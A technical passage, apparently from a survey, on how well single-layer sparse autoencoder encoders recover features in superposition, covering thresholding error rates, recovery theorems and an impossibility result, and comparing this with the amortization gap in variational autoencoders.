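The condition for exact support recovery fails at M = 4,096, N = 1,000,000 and K = 100, but most features can still be read correctly. With a threshold τ and strengths of one, an inactive feature causes a false positive when its interference exceeds τ, and an active feature is missed when its interference is below τ − 1. At τ = 0.7, these limits are 4.48 and 1.93 standard deviations from zero. Each of the 999,900 inactive features has a 3.7 in a million chance of causing a false positive, so about four false positives are expected. Each of the 100 active features has a 2.7% chance of being missed, so about three misses are expected.

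The encoder therefore reports about 97 of the 100 correct features and four wrong ones. It recovers the exact support for about one code in 600. TopK typically misses three correct features and reports three wrong ones instead, and it recovers the exact support about 1% of the time. Both encoders also get the strengths of the features they find wrong by about 0.16.

Suppose half the active features have strength 0.316 and the other half 1.378. The average squared strength is still one, so interference and false positives stay the same, but the MAR is now 0.1.

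| Threshold | False positives | Misses, equal strengths | Misses, half the features weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 687 | 0.07 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 26 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the encoder finds nearly all the strong features and almost none of the weak ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.316 would find half of the weak features but would also produce about 21,500 false positives. No threshold between these two values gives a usable result for the weak features.

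Real strengths probably vary more smoothly. In SAEs that Vompa trained on Qwen3-4B, an open language model, they fall off steeply, with some extreme values. If strengths follow an exponential distribution with the same average square, the weakest of 100 features is typically weak enough to make the MAR around 0.0001. Thresholding then cannot recover the code exactly at any realistic width. At a threshold of 0.7, the encoder finds about 38 of the 100 features, but those 38 carry about nine tenths of the total squared strength. An SAE could miss most of the active features and still reconstruct the activation fairly well, because weak features contribute little to reconstruction error.

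Fletcher and colleagues left partial recovery of this kind as an open problem. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour then proved a guarantee for it in *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010). Under conditions on the dictionary, a fixed threshold produces no false positives with high probability and finds every feature whose squared strength is far enough above a level that depends on the average. It may miss weaker features.

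### When directions are not random

The results so far assume that overlaps are independent and average out to zero. Bajwa and colleagues instead use a fixed dictionary and draw the support uniformly at random. They make no assumption about signs, so their theorem also covers non-negative codes. They require both the coherence μ and the average coherence to be small. The average coherence is the largest absolute value of any feature's mean overlap with all the others.

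The average matters because non-negative strengths cannot cancel a systematic overlap. If every pair of directions overlapped by 0.01, 100 active features of strength 1 would raise the reading of every inactive feature by 1. Such a common shift largely leaves TopK unaffected, but a fixed threshold could allow for it only if the total strength were the same for every input.

The theorem shows what a dictionary needs, but its constants are too large for practical use. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it gives no guarantee even when only one feature is active.

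Some features are also active far more often than others. Ruetz and Schnass (2020), in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, extend the analysis of thresholding to this case, with random signs. The quantity that has to be small for each feature i is

Σ_{j≠i} p_j (d_i · d_j)²,

where p_j is the probability that feature j is active. With strengths of one, this is the variance of the interference on feature i. In the worked case it is 0.024. A single feature that is active in 10% of texts and has an overlap of 0.4 with d_i would add 0.016, while one that is active in one text in 10,000 would add almost nothing. Frequent features therefore need directions that overlap little with the rest.

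Ruetz and Schnass also derive encoder weights suited to known frequencies. If P is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities p_j, then w_i should be proportional to (DPDᵀ)⁻¹d_i. When strengths are ±1 with random signs, DPDᵀ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so these weights give less weight to the directions in which activations vary most. An SAE encoder can learn such weights and could do better than the figures for W = Dᵀ. For random directions and equal frequencies, they offer no advantage because the covariance is nearly the same in every direction.

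Neither analysis covers features that tend to occur together and have similar directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related in the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how correlated features can be arranged so that their interference reinforces the signal. The reinforcement is imperfect for inputs that combine features differently from the training data.

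The earlier example of "Christmas" and "December", with an overlap of 0.4, shows both effects. When both are active at strength one in the worked case, each reading is about 1.4, and a threshold of 0.7 almost never misses either. In a text about Christmas in July, the reading for "December" is 0.4 plus the usual interference. It passes the threshold 2.7% of the time, about 7,000 times as often as an unrelated feature. If 200 inactive features overlapped this much with "Christmas", they would cause about five false positives, more than the rest of the million features combined. An inactive feature that overlapped this much with each of two active ones would pass the threshold about three times out of four.

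Clusters of similar directions can make the lasso fail too. Wainwright gives a condition that must hold even without noise. This condition is violated when an inactive direction has an overlap of 0.4 with each of three mutually perpendicular active directions, because the overlaps add up to 1.2 and the condition allows at most 1. If all three active strengths are 1, the inactive feature's reading is also 1.2, higher than the active readings of 1, so TopK picks it as well.

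## Under what conditions does a single-layer encoder provably succeed?

A single-layer encoder can return exact codes if the feature directions suit the combinations of features that actually occur. With other directions, it may still find the support, the set of active features. The output of a ReLU encoder with W = Dᵀ and no bias equals the code whenever the total interference is zero on every active feature and zero or less on every inactive one. Random directions almost never meet the first requirement, but training can arrange a network's directions to meet it.

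### Opposite pairs

In the simplest helpful arrangement, two features have opposite directions, d_2 = −d_1. If only feature 1 is active, at strength a, the readings are a and −a. ReLU sets the second to zero, so the output is exact at any strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes such pairs in small autoencoders that compress sparse, uncorrelated features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them with a ReLU.

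M dimensions can hold 2M features if each of M perpendicular axes has two features pointing in opposite directions. The encoder is then exact for any number of active features, as long as no two of them share an axis. With 4,096 dimensions, 8,192 features and 100 of them active at random, about 54% of codes meet this condition.

When the features d_1 and −d_1 are both active, they offset each other. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 leave an activation of 0.2 along d_1, and the encoder returns (0.2, 0). The encoder always returns the sparsest non-negative code that explains the activation, as basis pursuit would. This dictionary therefore has no amortization gap, and any failure to recover the original features arises when the network writes them into the activation. The impossibility theorem for SAE encoders assumes restricted isometry, so it does not apply here. Restricted isometry fails because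 d_1 and −d_1 are linearly dependent.

Opposite pairs only double the number of features. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) replaced the ReLU in the same toy model with an odd power, such as the cube, which shrinks small interference much more than it shrinks a full-strength reading. Each feature is active independently with probability p. With a cube and well-spread directions, the model can reduce the squared error by order pM³, compared with order pM without superposition, provided p is below about 1/M³. That amounts to reading a fixed share of the variance of M³ features. But when M³ features are each active with probability 1/M³, only one is active on average, so the gain again comes from codes with very few features active at once.

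### Features that help each other's readings

Interference can also be useful. Suppose two features share one direction d and always occur together at the same strength a. The activation is 2a·d. With weights d/2 for both features, each reading is correctly a, and half of it comes from the other feature. If one feature ever occurs alone, both readings are a/2 instead of a and 0.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* states the general case. If all the codes that occur lie in a subspace of at most M dimensions, the matrix of readings G can be the projection onto that subspace. Projecting a code that already lies there leaves it unchanged, so every reading is exact even though N > M. The interference on feature i then equals

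(1 − G_ii) s_i,

which is exactly the part of the strength that the feature's own contribution lacks. The impossibility theorem assumes that every support can occur, and here the correlations rule most supports out.

Real data only come close to such a subspace. To see how training handles such data, the researchers built an autoencoder whose true features are known. Each feature represents one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Its value is 1 if the word occurs in a passage and 0 otherwise. The network compresses these 10,000 values into a few hundred dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU.

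The names of the months formed a circle, with January nearer to February than to August. None of the twelve directions was perpendicular to another, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. Context mattered even more for words about the Beatles. The network barely responded to the word "Beatles" on its own. In ordinary passages it explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of passages containing "Beatles". A negative bias suppressed false positives in passages that had similar words but didn't mention the band.

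In a version with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be read linearly and another 4,073 could be read only with the ReLU. The test used a loose standard, counting a word as readable if the decoder explained half of its variance, averaged over text that resembles the training data. An encoder that depends on context in this way will miss "Beatles" in unusual passages, where somebody might most want to detect it.

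Training produces either helpful interference or opposite pairs, depending on how many dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a ring, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same ring when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, used opposite pairs from 6 to 10, and gave each feature its own dimension at 12. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, also favours the correlated arrangement. This is because the projection needs a total squared weight of only M, while giving every feature a direction of length one needs N.

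### Training the dictionary together with the encoder

In these toy models, the feature directions are trained together with the decoder that reads them. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) did this with a TopK encoder in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They drew codes with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active, and trained D and W together so that TopK(WDs) approximated s. The training used the true codes, which are never available when training an SAE on a language model.

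In a test of the result, the codes that the first encoder recovered were used to predict the activations of a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start. They did so almost perfectly once the number of dimensions M exceeded K ln(N/K), or about 111 for K = 32 active features. Compressed sensing starts to work at a number of dimensions of this order, so a single-layer encoder can do well there if the dictionary has adapted to it.

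The test was easy in some respects. The codes came from drawing 1,024 strengths uniformly and keeping the largest, so with 32 active features all strengths lie between about 0.97 and 1. The data therefore has almost no weak features, which cause most of the trouble for thresholding. A linear prediction can also be good despite an occasional wrong feature. The paper describes no separate test codes for this experiment. The result shows good average performance on a favourable distribution, which is compatible with every lower bound for uniform recovery.

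Language models aren't trained to suit an SAE, but their later layers also extract features with weighted sums and nonlinear functions, which could push the directions the same way. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary TopK SAE on each of two networks, using activations alone. One SAE's codes predicted the other's much better than one network's raw activations predicted the other's, though the score was lower than in the supervised experiment.

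### The minimum of the SAE loss

An arrangement that some encoder can read is useful only if training finds that encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* asks which weights minimize the reconstruction error. Features are independent, and each is zero with probability S and positive otherwise. The SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder:

f(x) = σ(Wx), x̂ = Wᵀf(x).

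By the first theorem, W = Dᵀ minimizes the loss when the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Extra rows of W can be zero, and the order of the features does not matter.

This solution can have a perfect loss but return the wrong code. In the paper's example of "feature shrinking", feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. The code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) gives the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is exact, but feature 2, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than feature 1. In the example of "feature vanishing", the three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0) for the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3).

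The two examples mix errors caused by the encoder with errors that any search for sparse codes would also make. In the first, the SAE returns the sparsest code that fits the activation, so a search for sparse codes would return the same one. In the second, all three features are active in two dimensions, and (0.4, 0.2, 0) fits the activation as well as the original code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) does, so no method that looks for sparsity would return the original. The encoder causes only the difference between (0.4, 0.2, 0) and its output, (0.3, 0, 0).

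The theorem is also too broad. It holds for opposite pairs, where the loss is zero, but not for three directions at 120 degrees if two features of similar strength ever occur together. When two features are active at equal strength, each reading is half the true strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as the activation. Making W slightly larger reduces this error at a steady rate, while the error this adds for codes with one active feature is negligible at first, so W = Dᵀ is not the minimum. The published proof shows only that the average residual is zero, which does not establish a minimum. It also treats all pairs in a group as having the same negative overlap, but neighbouring directions in a pentagon have an overlap of +0.31.

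As described earlier, W = Dᵀ exactly recovers codes with one active feature if no overlap is positive. This result is better supported, and it applies as S approaches 1. According to another theorem, this solution is unique except for the order of its rows when the SAE has exactly N features, although the written proof covers only a case with two perpendicular directions. The solution is not unique when the SAE has extra features, because two copies of a row, each divided by √2, reconstruct as well as the original.

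"Extreme sparsity" here means that the average number of active features, N(1 − S), is small. A small chance of each feature being active is not enough if there are many features. With 200 features and S = 0.9999, about 1% of non-empty codes have two or more active features, but with a million features and the same S, the average code has 100. SAEs on language models typically have dozens of active features.

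In the paper's synthetic test, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each SAE feature responded to fewer true features as S rose. This trend matches the theorem, but the test falls outside the theorem's assumptions, since at most 40 non-zero directions in 20 dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. The paper's proposed remedy gives some dimensions of the activation more weight in the loss. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, this raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. Reweighting cannot restore a cancelled pair, because the residual there is zero under any weighting.

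### Finding the directions from a random start

A minimum may be hard to reach. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a form of gradient descent finds every feature direction from random initial weights. They assume that

- codes are non-negative, and K stays constant as N grows
- a feature has a substantial strength on average when it is active
- among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is far below 1/√N
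- different directions have overlaps that shrink towards zero.

Any other dictionary that meets these assumptions and explains the same activations must contain the same directions as D, apart from differences in order and length, small errors, and the splitting of a feature into several. This partly answers whether a collection of activations determines D.

With a million features, the limit on co-occurrence means that no feature may accompany another in more than about one text in a thousand, so "Christmas" and "December" would violate it. The theorem also excludes the correlated features above that improved each other's readings, because they co-occur too often. In simulations with 256 features and three active, the share of recovered directions dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√N, or 1/16.

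The algorithm, called bias adaptation, replaces the sparsity penalty with direct control over how often each SAE feature fires. Gradient descent trains the weights. At intervals, the algorithm lowers the bias of any feature that fires more often than a target frequency p and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. The practical version divides the SAE's features into groups, each with half the target frequency of the previous group, to suit both common and rare features. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, this version matched TopK's balance of sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent features across random starts.

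The proof covers a simpler procedure, in which the true directions are random Gaussian vectors, the activation function is a smooth version of ReLU, and all biases stay fixed at one negative value. Chen and colleagues justify the fixed bias by showing that the readings stay approximately Gaussian for a constant number of steps, so a fixed bias corresponds to a fixed firing frequency. They also make the SAE's output so small that its features do not influence one another during training. They prove that, with high probability, every true direction has an SAE feature whose weights point almost exactly along it after a constant number of steps.

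Because the SAE's features train independently, each true direction needs one that happens to start close to it. When all active strengths are equal, this takes roughly

N · (1/p)^K

For 384 true features, three active and p = 0.01, the guarantee requires 384 million SAE features. In the simulations, three times as many SAE features as true ones were enough. The SAE's output was not small in these simulations, so once one SAE feature had learned a direction, the reconstruction removed that direction from the residual and the other features learned something else. The training gradient therefore includes a form of explaining away that the finished encoder lacks.

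The theorem guarantees recovery of the directions but not of the codes, and the bias it uses would give poor codes. An SAE feature fires by chance on a fraction p of the activations that lack its true feature, and p has to be much larger than 1/N. Even with only one SAE feature per direction, each activation then triggers about Np false positives, which outnumber the K true features as N grows. Raising the thresholds after training would remove most of these false positives, because for constant K and random directions the interference is small compared with the feature strengths. This last claim comes from the typical-case results for thresholding, not from the paper.

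### Starting close to the true dictionary

Older theorems do concern the code, but they assume that the weights are already nearly right. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, take a ReLU encoder whose rows each lie within a distance δ of the true direction. Let the strengths lie between a and c, with mean m. The direction of every other feature, active or not, overlaps with w_i by at most δ + μ, where μ is the coherence, so the interference on feature i averages at most mK(δ + μ). They set the threshold to twice that amount. Active features always pass if

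(1 − δ)a ≥ (c + 2m)K(δ + μ),

and the chance that a given inactive feature passes is at most exp(−2Km²/(c − a)²).

The randomness contributes little here because interference can never exceed cK(δ + μ), so a threshold at that value produces no false positives. If the mean strength is at least half the maximum, the inequality above guarantees that active features also pass this threshold. The encoder then finds the support of every K-sparse code with strengths in the allowed range. As is usual for uniform guarantees, this requires Kμ to be small and M to grow at least as fast as K².

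A second theorem, about training, states that the average gradient of the reconstruction loss nearly vanishes close to the true dictionary, relative to its natural size. This requires K²μ to shrink as the problem grows, so by the Welch bound M must be of order K⁴ or more. Rangamani and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches this region or stays in it. Their simulations suggest a local minimum there, but they used codes with at most about two active features.

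*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2018) proves that if every row starts within a small multiple of 1/log M of its true direction, gradient descent on unlimited data moves the weights at a steady rate into a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. For M = 4,096, 1/ln M is 0.12, while two random unit vectors are about 1.4 apart, so a random start is much too far away. The proof also requires that the number of features exceed M by no more than a constant factor.

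Under the same conditions, the encoder identifies the active features with high probability, but the result depends heavily on the signs of the strengths. If strengths are positive or negative with mean zero, a threshold at half the smallest strength gives the correct signs for K up to M/log M, because the interference mostly cancels. For non-negative strengths, the proof requires μ ≤ δ/K and K to be at most of order 1/δ². Combined with the Welch bound, this means M must grow at least as fast as K³ when N is about 2M or more. Nguyen and colleagues say the restriction on K may be a limitation of their analysis, and the better results for random directions suggest that it is, at least for random dictionaries.

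### Reconciling these results with the impossibility theorem

| Result | Codes covered | Weights or dictionary | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pairs | No pair active together | W = Dᵀ, no bias | Exact strengths |
| Helpful interference, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* | Codes in an M-dimensional subspace | Directions fitted to the correlations | Exact strengths |
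| Liu and colleagues | Random codes with nearly equal strengths | Trained together, using the true codes | Accurate prediction of activations, by experiment |
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | One active feature | Minimum of the loss, no positive overlaps | Exact strengths |
| Chen and colleagues | Constant K, rare co-occurrence | Random start, very wide SAE | Directions only |
| Rangamani and colleagues | K times coherence small | Rows already near the true directions | Support, with high probability |
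| Nguyen and colleagues | Random codes, with limits on K | Rows start near the true directions | Support with high probability, and convergence to near D |
| Impossibility theorem, O'Neill and colleagues | Every K-sparse code, K ≥ 2 | Any weights, N > M | Exact strengths impossible |

O'Neill and colleagues say the local results do not contradict their theorem because it concerns all K-sparse codes. That is correct, but the main difference is between recovering exact strengths and recovering supports. When strengths vary continuously, a guarantee of exact strengths would usually fail even if it covered only most codes. By contrast, the first theorem of Rangamani and colleagues nearly gives correct supports for all codes, and the impossibility theorem does not rule that out.

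Initialization does not reconcile the results either. It affects whether gradient descent finds good weights, but the impossibility theorem rules out every W, including the weights a perfect training run would produce. An SAE that started at the true dictionary and stayed there would still return wrong strengths.

The local theorems require the encoder to identify which features are active, while the impossibility theorem requires it to recover their strengths. The same encoder can meet the first standard and fail the second. With the 4,097 directions in 4,096 dimensions described earlier, W = Dᵀ finds the right 100 features when all strengths are equal but underestimates each strength by about 2.4%. Recovering the strengths still requires running least squares on the features the encoder found.

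## How does this gap compare with the one in variational autoencoders?

In variational autoencoders, the amortization gap is the log-likelihood a model loses by using one network to do inference for every input. O'Neill and colleagues borrowed the term for SAEs, whose encoders play a similar role. The two gaps have the same structure but different causes. The SAE theorems also compare the encoder's output with a true code, which a variational autoencoder doesn't have.

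### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each data point x, such as an image, as generated from a list of hidden variables s with a simple prior distribution p(s), usually a standard Gaussian. A neural network called the decoder turns s into a distribution p(x|s) over data points. Inference goes the other way, from a given x to the values of s that could have produced it. The exact answer is the posterior distribution p(s|x), but computing it requires an integral over all possible s, which is infeasible when the decoder is a neural network.

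A VAE therefore approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution q(s|x), usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates. A second network, the inference network or encoder, takes x and outputs the mean and variance of each coordinate. Training adjusts both networks to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO),

ELBO(q) = log p(x) − KL(q(s|x) ‖ p(s|x)).

The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is exactly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the true posterior, which measures the error in q. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

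Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this shortfall into two parts. Let q* be the best distribution of the chosen type for one particular x. Then

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)].

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which arises because no distribution of the chosen type matches the posterior. The second is the amortization gap, which arises because the encoder does not return the best distribution of that type.

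To find q*, they ignored the encoder and optimized the mean and variance separately for each image, starting from the prior, until the ELBO stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) by computing two lower bounds from random samples and taking the higher one. This took a lot of computation, so they used only 1,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The table shows their results for independent Gaussians in nats, the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms.

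| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, one bit per colour value | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

CIFAR images contain about four times as many values as MNIST images, but their amortization gap per value is still about seven times as large. Cremer and colleagues also trained a VAE with a more flexible q on CIFAR. Its approximation gap was only 1.60 nats, but its amortization gap was 42.12 nats. On Fashion-MNIST, widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats.

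One of their experiments comes close to the SAE case. They kept a trained MNIST decoder fixed and trained a new encoder that was a single linear map. The amortization gap was 43 nats, while the approximation gap was 1.9. The amortization gap fell to 13 nats when they added small networks after the linear map to transform the hidden variables and let some coordinates influence others. ReLU doesn't mix coordinates this way because it acts on each reading separately.

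Superposition cannot explain the 43 nats, however, because the VAE had 50 hidden variables and 784 pixels, so N was far smaller than M. A linear encoder does badly there because the decoder is nonlinear. An SAE has a linear decoder, and its encoder fails because there are more features than dimensions.

Later work has mostly agreed. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) still describes the amortization gap as often the larger part. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) adds a third part, the optimization gap, defined as the difference between the trained encoder and the best encoder with the same architecture. Cremer and colleagues count this as part of the amortization gap. The distinction matters for SAEs because the impossibility theorem concerns only the best possible encoder, while any measurement on a trained SAE also includes the effects of imperfect training.

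### The gap for one activation

Sparse coding also has a probabilistic reading. Suppose that x equals Ds plus Gaussian noise with variance v in each dimension, and that each strength has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−β|s_i|). By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

‖x − Ds‖²/(2v) + β‖s‖₁.

Multiplying by v gives the lasso objective with λ = βv, so the lasso returns the most probable code. If strengths cannot be negative, an exponential prior gives the same objective. The Laplace prior justifies the penalty but does not describe sparse codes realistically, since exact zeros appear in the most probable code but almost never in a code drawn from the prior.

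*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* treats an SAE encoder as a learned shortcut to this most probable code. Up to a constant factor, it defines the amortization gap for one activation as

Δ(x) = Q(f(x)) − min_s Q(s), where Q(s) = ½‖x − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁.

This gap corresponds to ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) in a variational autoencoder, with the lasso objective in place of the negative ELBO and a single code in place of a distribution. Running FISTA on each activation gives the minimum of the lasso objective.

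TopK SAEs don't need a penalty on strengths, so the natural version of the gap is the encoder's reconstruction error minus the lowest error that any code with K active features can achieve. Finding that lowest error is NP-hard, so a better code from an iterative method gives only a lower bound on the gap.

### A small gap can hide a wrong code

The definition above measures a gap in the objective. O'Neill and colleagues instead describe the gap as a difference between codes. Like Barin-Pacela and colleagues, they measure it by the correlation between the recovered and true codes. One could also count errors in the support. These measures can disagree even in a very small problem.

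This example reuses the three directions at 120 degrees, with the true code (1, 0.4, 0) and λ = 0.1. The table compares four codes for the same activation.

| Code | Objective | Gap in objective | Distance from true code | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso solution, (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | correct |
| True code, (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 | correct |
| ReLU encoder with W = Dᵀ, (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.45 | misses feature 2 |
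| Twice the true code, (2, 0.8, 0) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.08 | correct |

The encoder misses a feature, but it has the same gap in the objective as the true code because its smaller penalty exactly offsets its worse reconstruction. Doubling every strength makes the objective much worse but doesn't change the support. If the encoder doubled every strength for every input, the correlation with the true strengths would still be perfect.

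Similar directions can make the disagreement more extreme. Suppose two directions have an overlap of 0.98 and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. A code with feature 2 active instead of feature 1 has a gap of just 0.025 at the same λ, even though it is completely wrong.

Restricted isometry limits how far the objective and the code can diverge. Let s* be the lasso solution, and suppose that s* and f(x) each have at most K active features. Then

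Δ(x) ≥ ½‖D(f(x) − s*)‖² ≥ ½(1 − δ_2K)‖f(x) − s*‖².

The left-hand inequality holds because s* minimizes the sum of a squared error and a convex penalty. If δ_2K is well below one, a small gap means the encoder's code is close to the lasso's. With the two similar directions, δ_2 is 0.98, so the bound is weak.

Even a strong bound only limits the distance to s*, and the lasso's shrinkage separates s* from the true code. Reconstruction error alone is an even poorer guide to the true code. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee the correct code. In the earlier example, the code (2, 1.4, 1) reproduces the activation of (1, 0.4, 0) exactly.

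### When one function can serve every input

Using one function for all inputs does not have to give a worse fit than fitting separate parameters to each data point. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) compares the two approaches. The amortization gap can close if some function, which the paper calls an ideal inference function, maps every data point to its own best parameters. No such function exists if two identical data points need different parameters.

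Margossian and Blei's main theorem identifies the models that, in general, have such a function. In these models, which include VAEs, each data point has its own hidden variables and is linked to other data points only through parameters that the whole dataset shares, such as decoder weights. In a hidden Markov model, by contrast, each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the best parameters for one observation depend on the rest of the sequence. They show that for some hidden Markov models, no function of only part of the sequence is ideal, however large the network.

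In an intermediate case, each hidden variable depends on the previous observation. A network that received only the current observation could not close the gap even with 20 units per layer, while one that received both observations closed it with four per layer.

Even where an ideal function exists, the encoder has to be able to represent it. On 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, Margossian and Blei found that inference networks with layers of at least 64 units reached the same ELBO as separately fitted parameters. Cremer and colleagues measured a gap of 4.22 nats with 200-unit layers, but they made a different comparison. They held the decoder fixed and optimized q for each image until it stopped improving, while Margossian and Blei trained everything together for 5,000 passes through the data and could not guarantee that either method had converged.

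SAEs have an ideal inference function. For a fixed D and λ, the lasso solution for an activation x depends only on x, not on the other activations in the dataset. The true code also depends only on x when there is no noise and x determines it. For the three directions at 120 degrees, the earlier rule of subtracting the smallest scaled reading from all three is such a function. A single-layer encoder cannot compute it, but a ReLU network with a few more layers can compute it exactly.

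The same holds for larger dictionaries. As long as the support and signs of the lasso solution stay the same, the solution is a linear function of x plus a constant. If the solution is unique for every x, it is a continuous piecewise linear function of x, so a large enough ReLU network can represent it exactly. The network may have to be impractically large, because the number of pieces can grow with the number of possible supports.

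The unavoidable part of an SAE's gap therefore comes from the restricted form of its encoder, which the impossibility theorem relies on. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that parameter sharing itself is incompatible with the best code for each input. That is true for encoders with one linear map and a threshold, but not for shared functions in general.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) describes a similar gap that depends on architecture, in networks that infer a whole function from n example points. Part of the gap shrinks only as 1/n when the network averages its representations of the points, but as 1/n² when it averages their pairwise products.

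SAEs have no ideal inference function if the codes of different activations depend on one another. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* argues this for image models, which produce one activation for each patch of an image. An object usually covers several neighbouring patches, so the most probable code for one patch depends on the activations of the others. Standard SAEs encode each patch separately, so making the encoder larger could not supply the missing information. The paper's own SAE estimates part of each code from neighbouring patches. On synthetic data with known features, it recovered concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the new SAE also has a different training loss and learns its own dictionary.

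### Differences from the VAE case

The approximation gap has no direct counterpart in an SAE, because an SAE returns a single code rather than a distribution. Treating the code as a distribution concentrated at one point doesn't create one, because its KL divergence to a continuous posterior is infinite. The nearest equivalent is the difference between the lasso solution and the true code, which comes from the penalty and the noise rather than from a limited choice of distributions.

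BeFOND, the sparse coding model described earlier, does have an approximation gap. It gives each feature a probability and treats the features as independent once x is known. In the sprinkler example, however, explaining away makes rain and the sprinkler dependent once the lawn is known to be wet. Vafaii and colleagues note that independent on-or-off variables cannot represent all the dependencies that overlapping directions create. BeFOND's error in that example therefore remained even after its updates had converged.

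The two fields also judge inference by different standards. In a VAE, the correct answer is the posterior under the current decoder, and the decoder changes during training. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder adapts to the type of distribution used for q. In an MNIST model trained with independent Gaussians, the best independent Gaussian was only 0.4 nats worse than the best flexible distribution, compared with 23 nats worse in a model trained with the flexible distribution. Decoders with more hidden layers also had smaller approximation gaps.

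For a VAE, this adaptation is a legitimate way to make inference more accurate, because the aim is a good model of the data. An SAE's dictionary can also adapt to its encoder, but it may then move away from the directions the language model uses. Δ(x) could be small when measured with the learned dictionary, even though the codes describe the wrong features.

A VAE with no amortization gap may still have hidden variables that correspond to nothing in the world. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem assumes that a true code exists and concerns whether the encoder recovers it. A gap in nats therefore cannot be converted into a measure of how well an encoder recovers true codes, and the VAE measurements do not predict the size of the SAE gap.

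### Can a restricted encoder be an advantage?

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, argue that a weaker encoder can improve a VAE. Training chooses the decoder that maximizes

average log p(x) − min_f average KL(f(x) ‖ p(s|x)),

where f(x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs and the minimum is over all allowed encoders. The KL term penalizes decoders whose posteriors no allowed encoder can predict well. Allowing fewer encoders can only increase this penalty, which may stop the decoder from fitting accidents of the training data.

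Shu and colleagues restricted the encoder by adding noise to its input during training and by capping the size of its weights. They used three small image datasets on which VAEs tend to overfit. With the better of two noise settings, the log-likelihood of test images improved by about 0.5 nats on MNIST, 1.0 on OMNIGLOT (handwritten characters) and 0.5 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes. The combined approximation and amortization gap on test images fell on MNIST and the silhouettes but rose slightly on OMNIGLOT.

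Shu and colleagues also disagreed with Cremer and colleagues about large encoders. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder overfitted and made inference worse on new images, but they saw no comparable harm to the model's own log-likelihood. In the MNIST experiments of Shu and colleagues, a larger encoder lowered that log-likelihood by 0.5 to 0.8 nats compared with the ordinary encoder.

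*The Diffusion Encoder* takes the opposite view, that a decoder adapting to a limited encoder becomes limited too. In its toy example, a Gaussian encoder restricts the decoder to a mostly linear function. Both views can be right, since a restriction may help when overfitting is the main problem and hurt when the data need a more complex decoder. Margossian and Blei leave open how accurate amortized inference is on new data.

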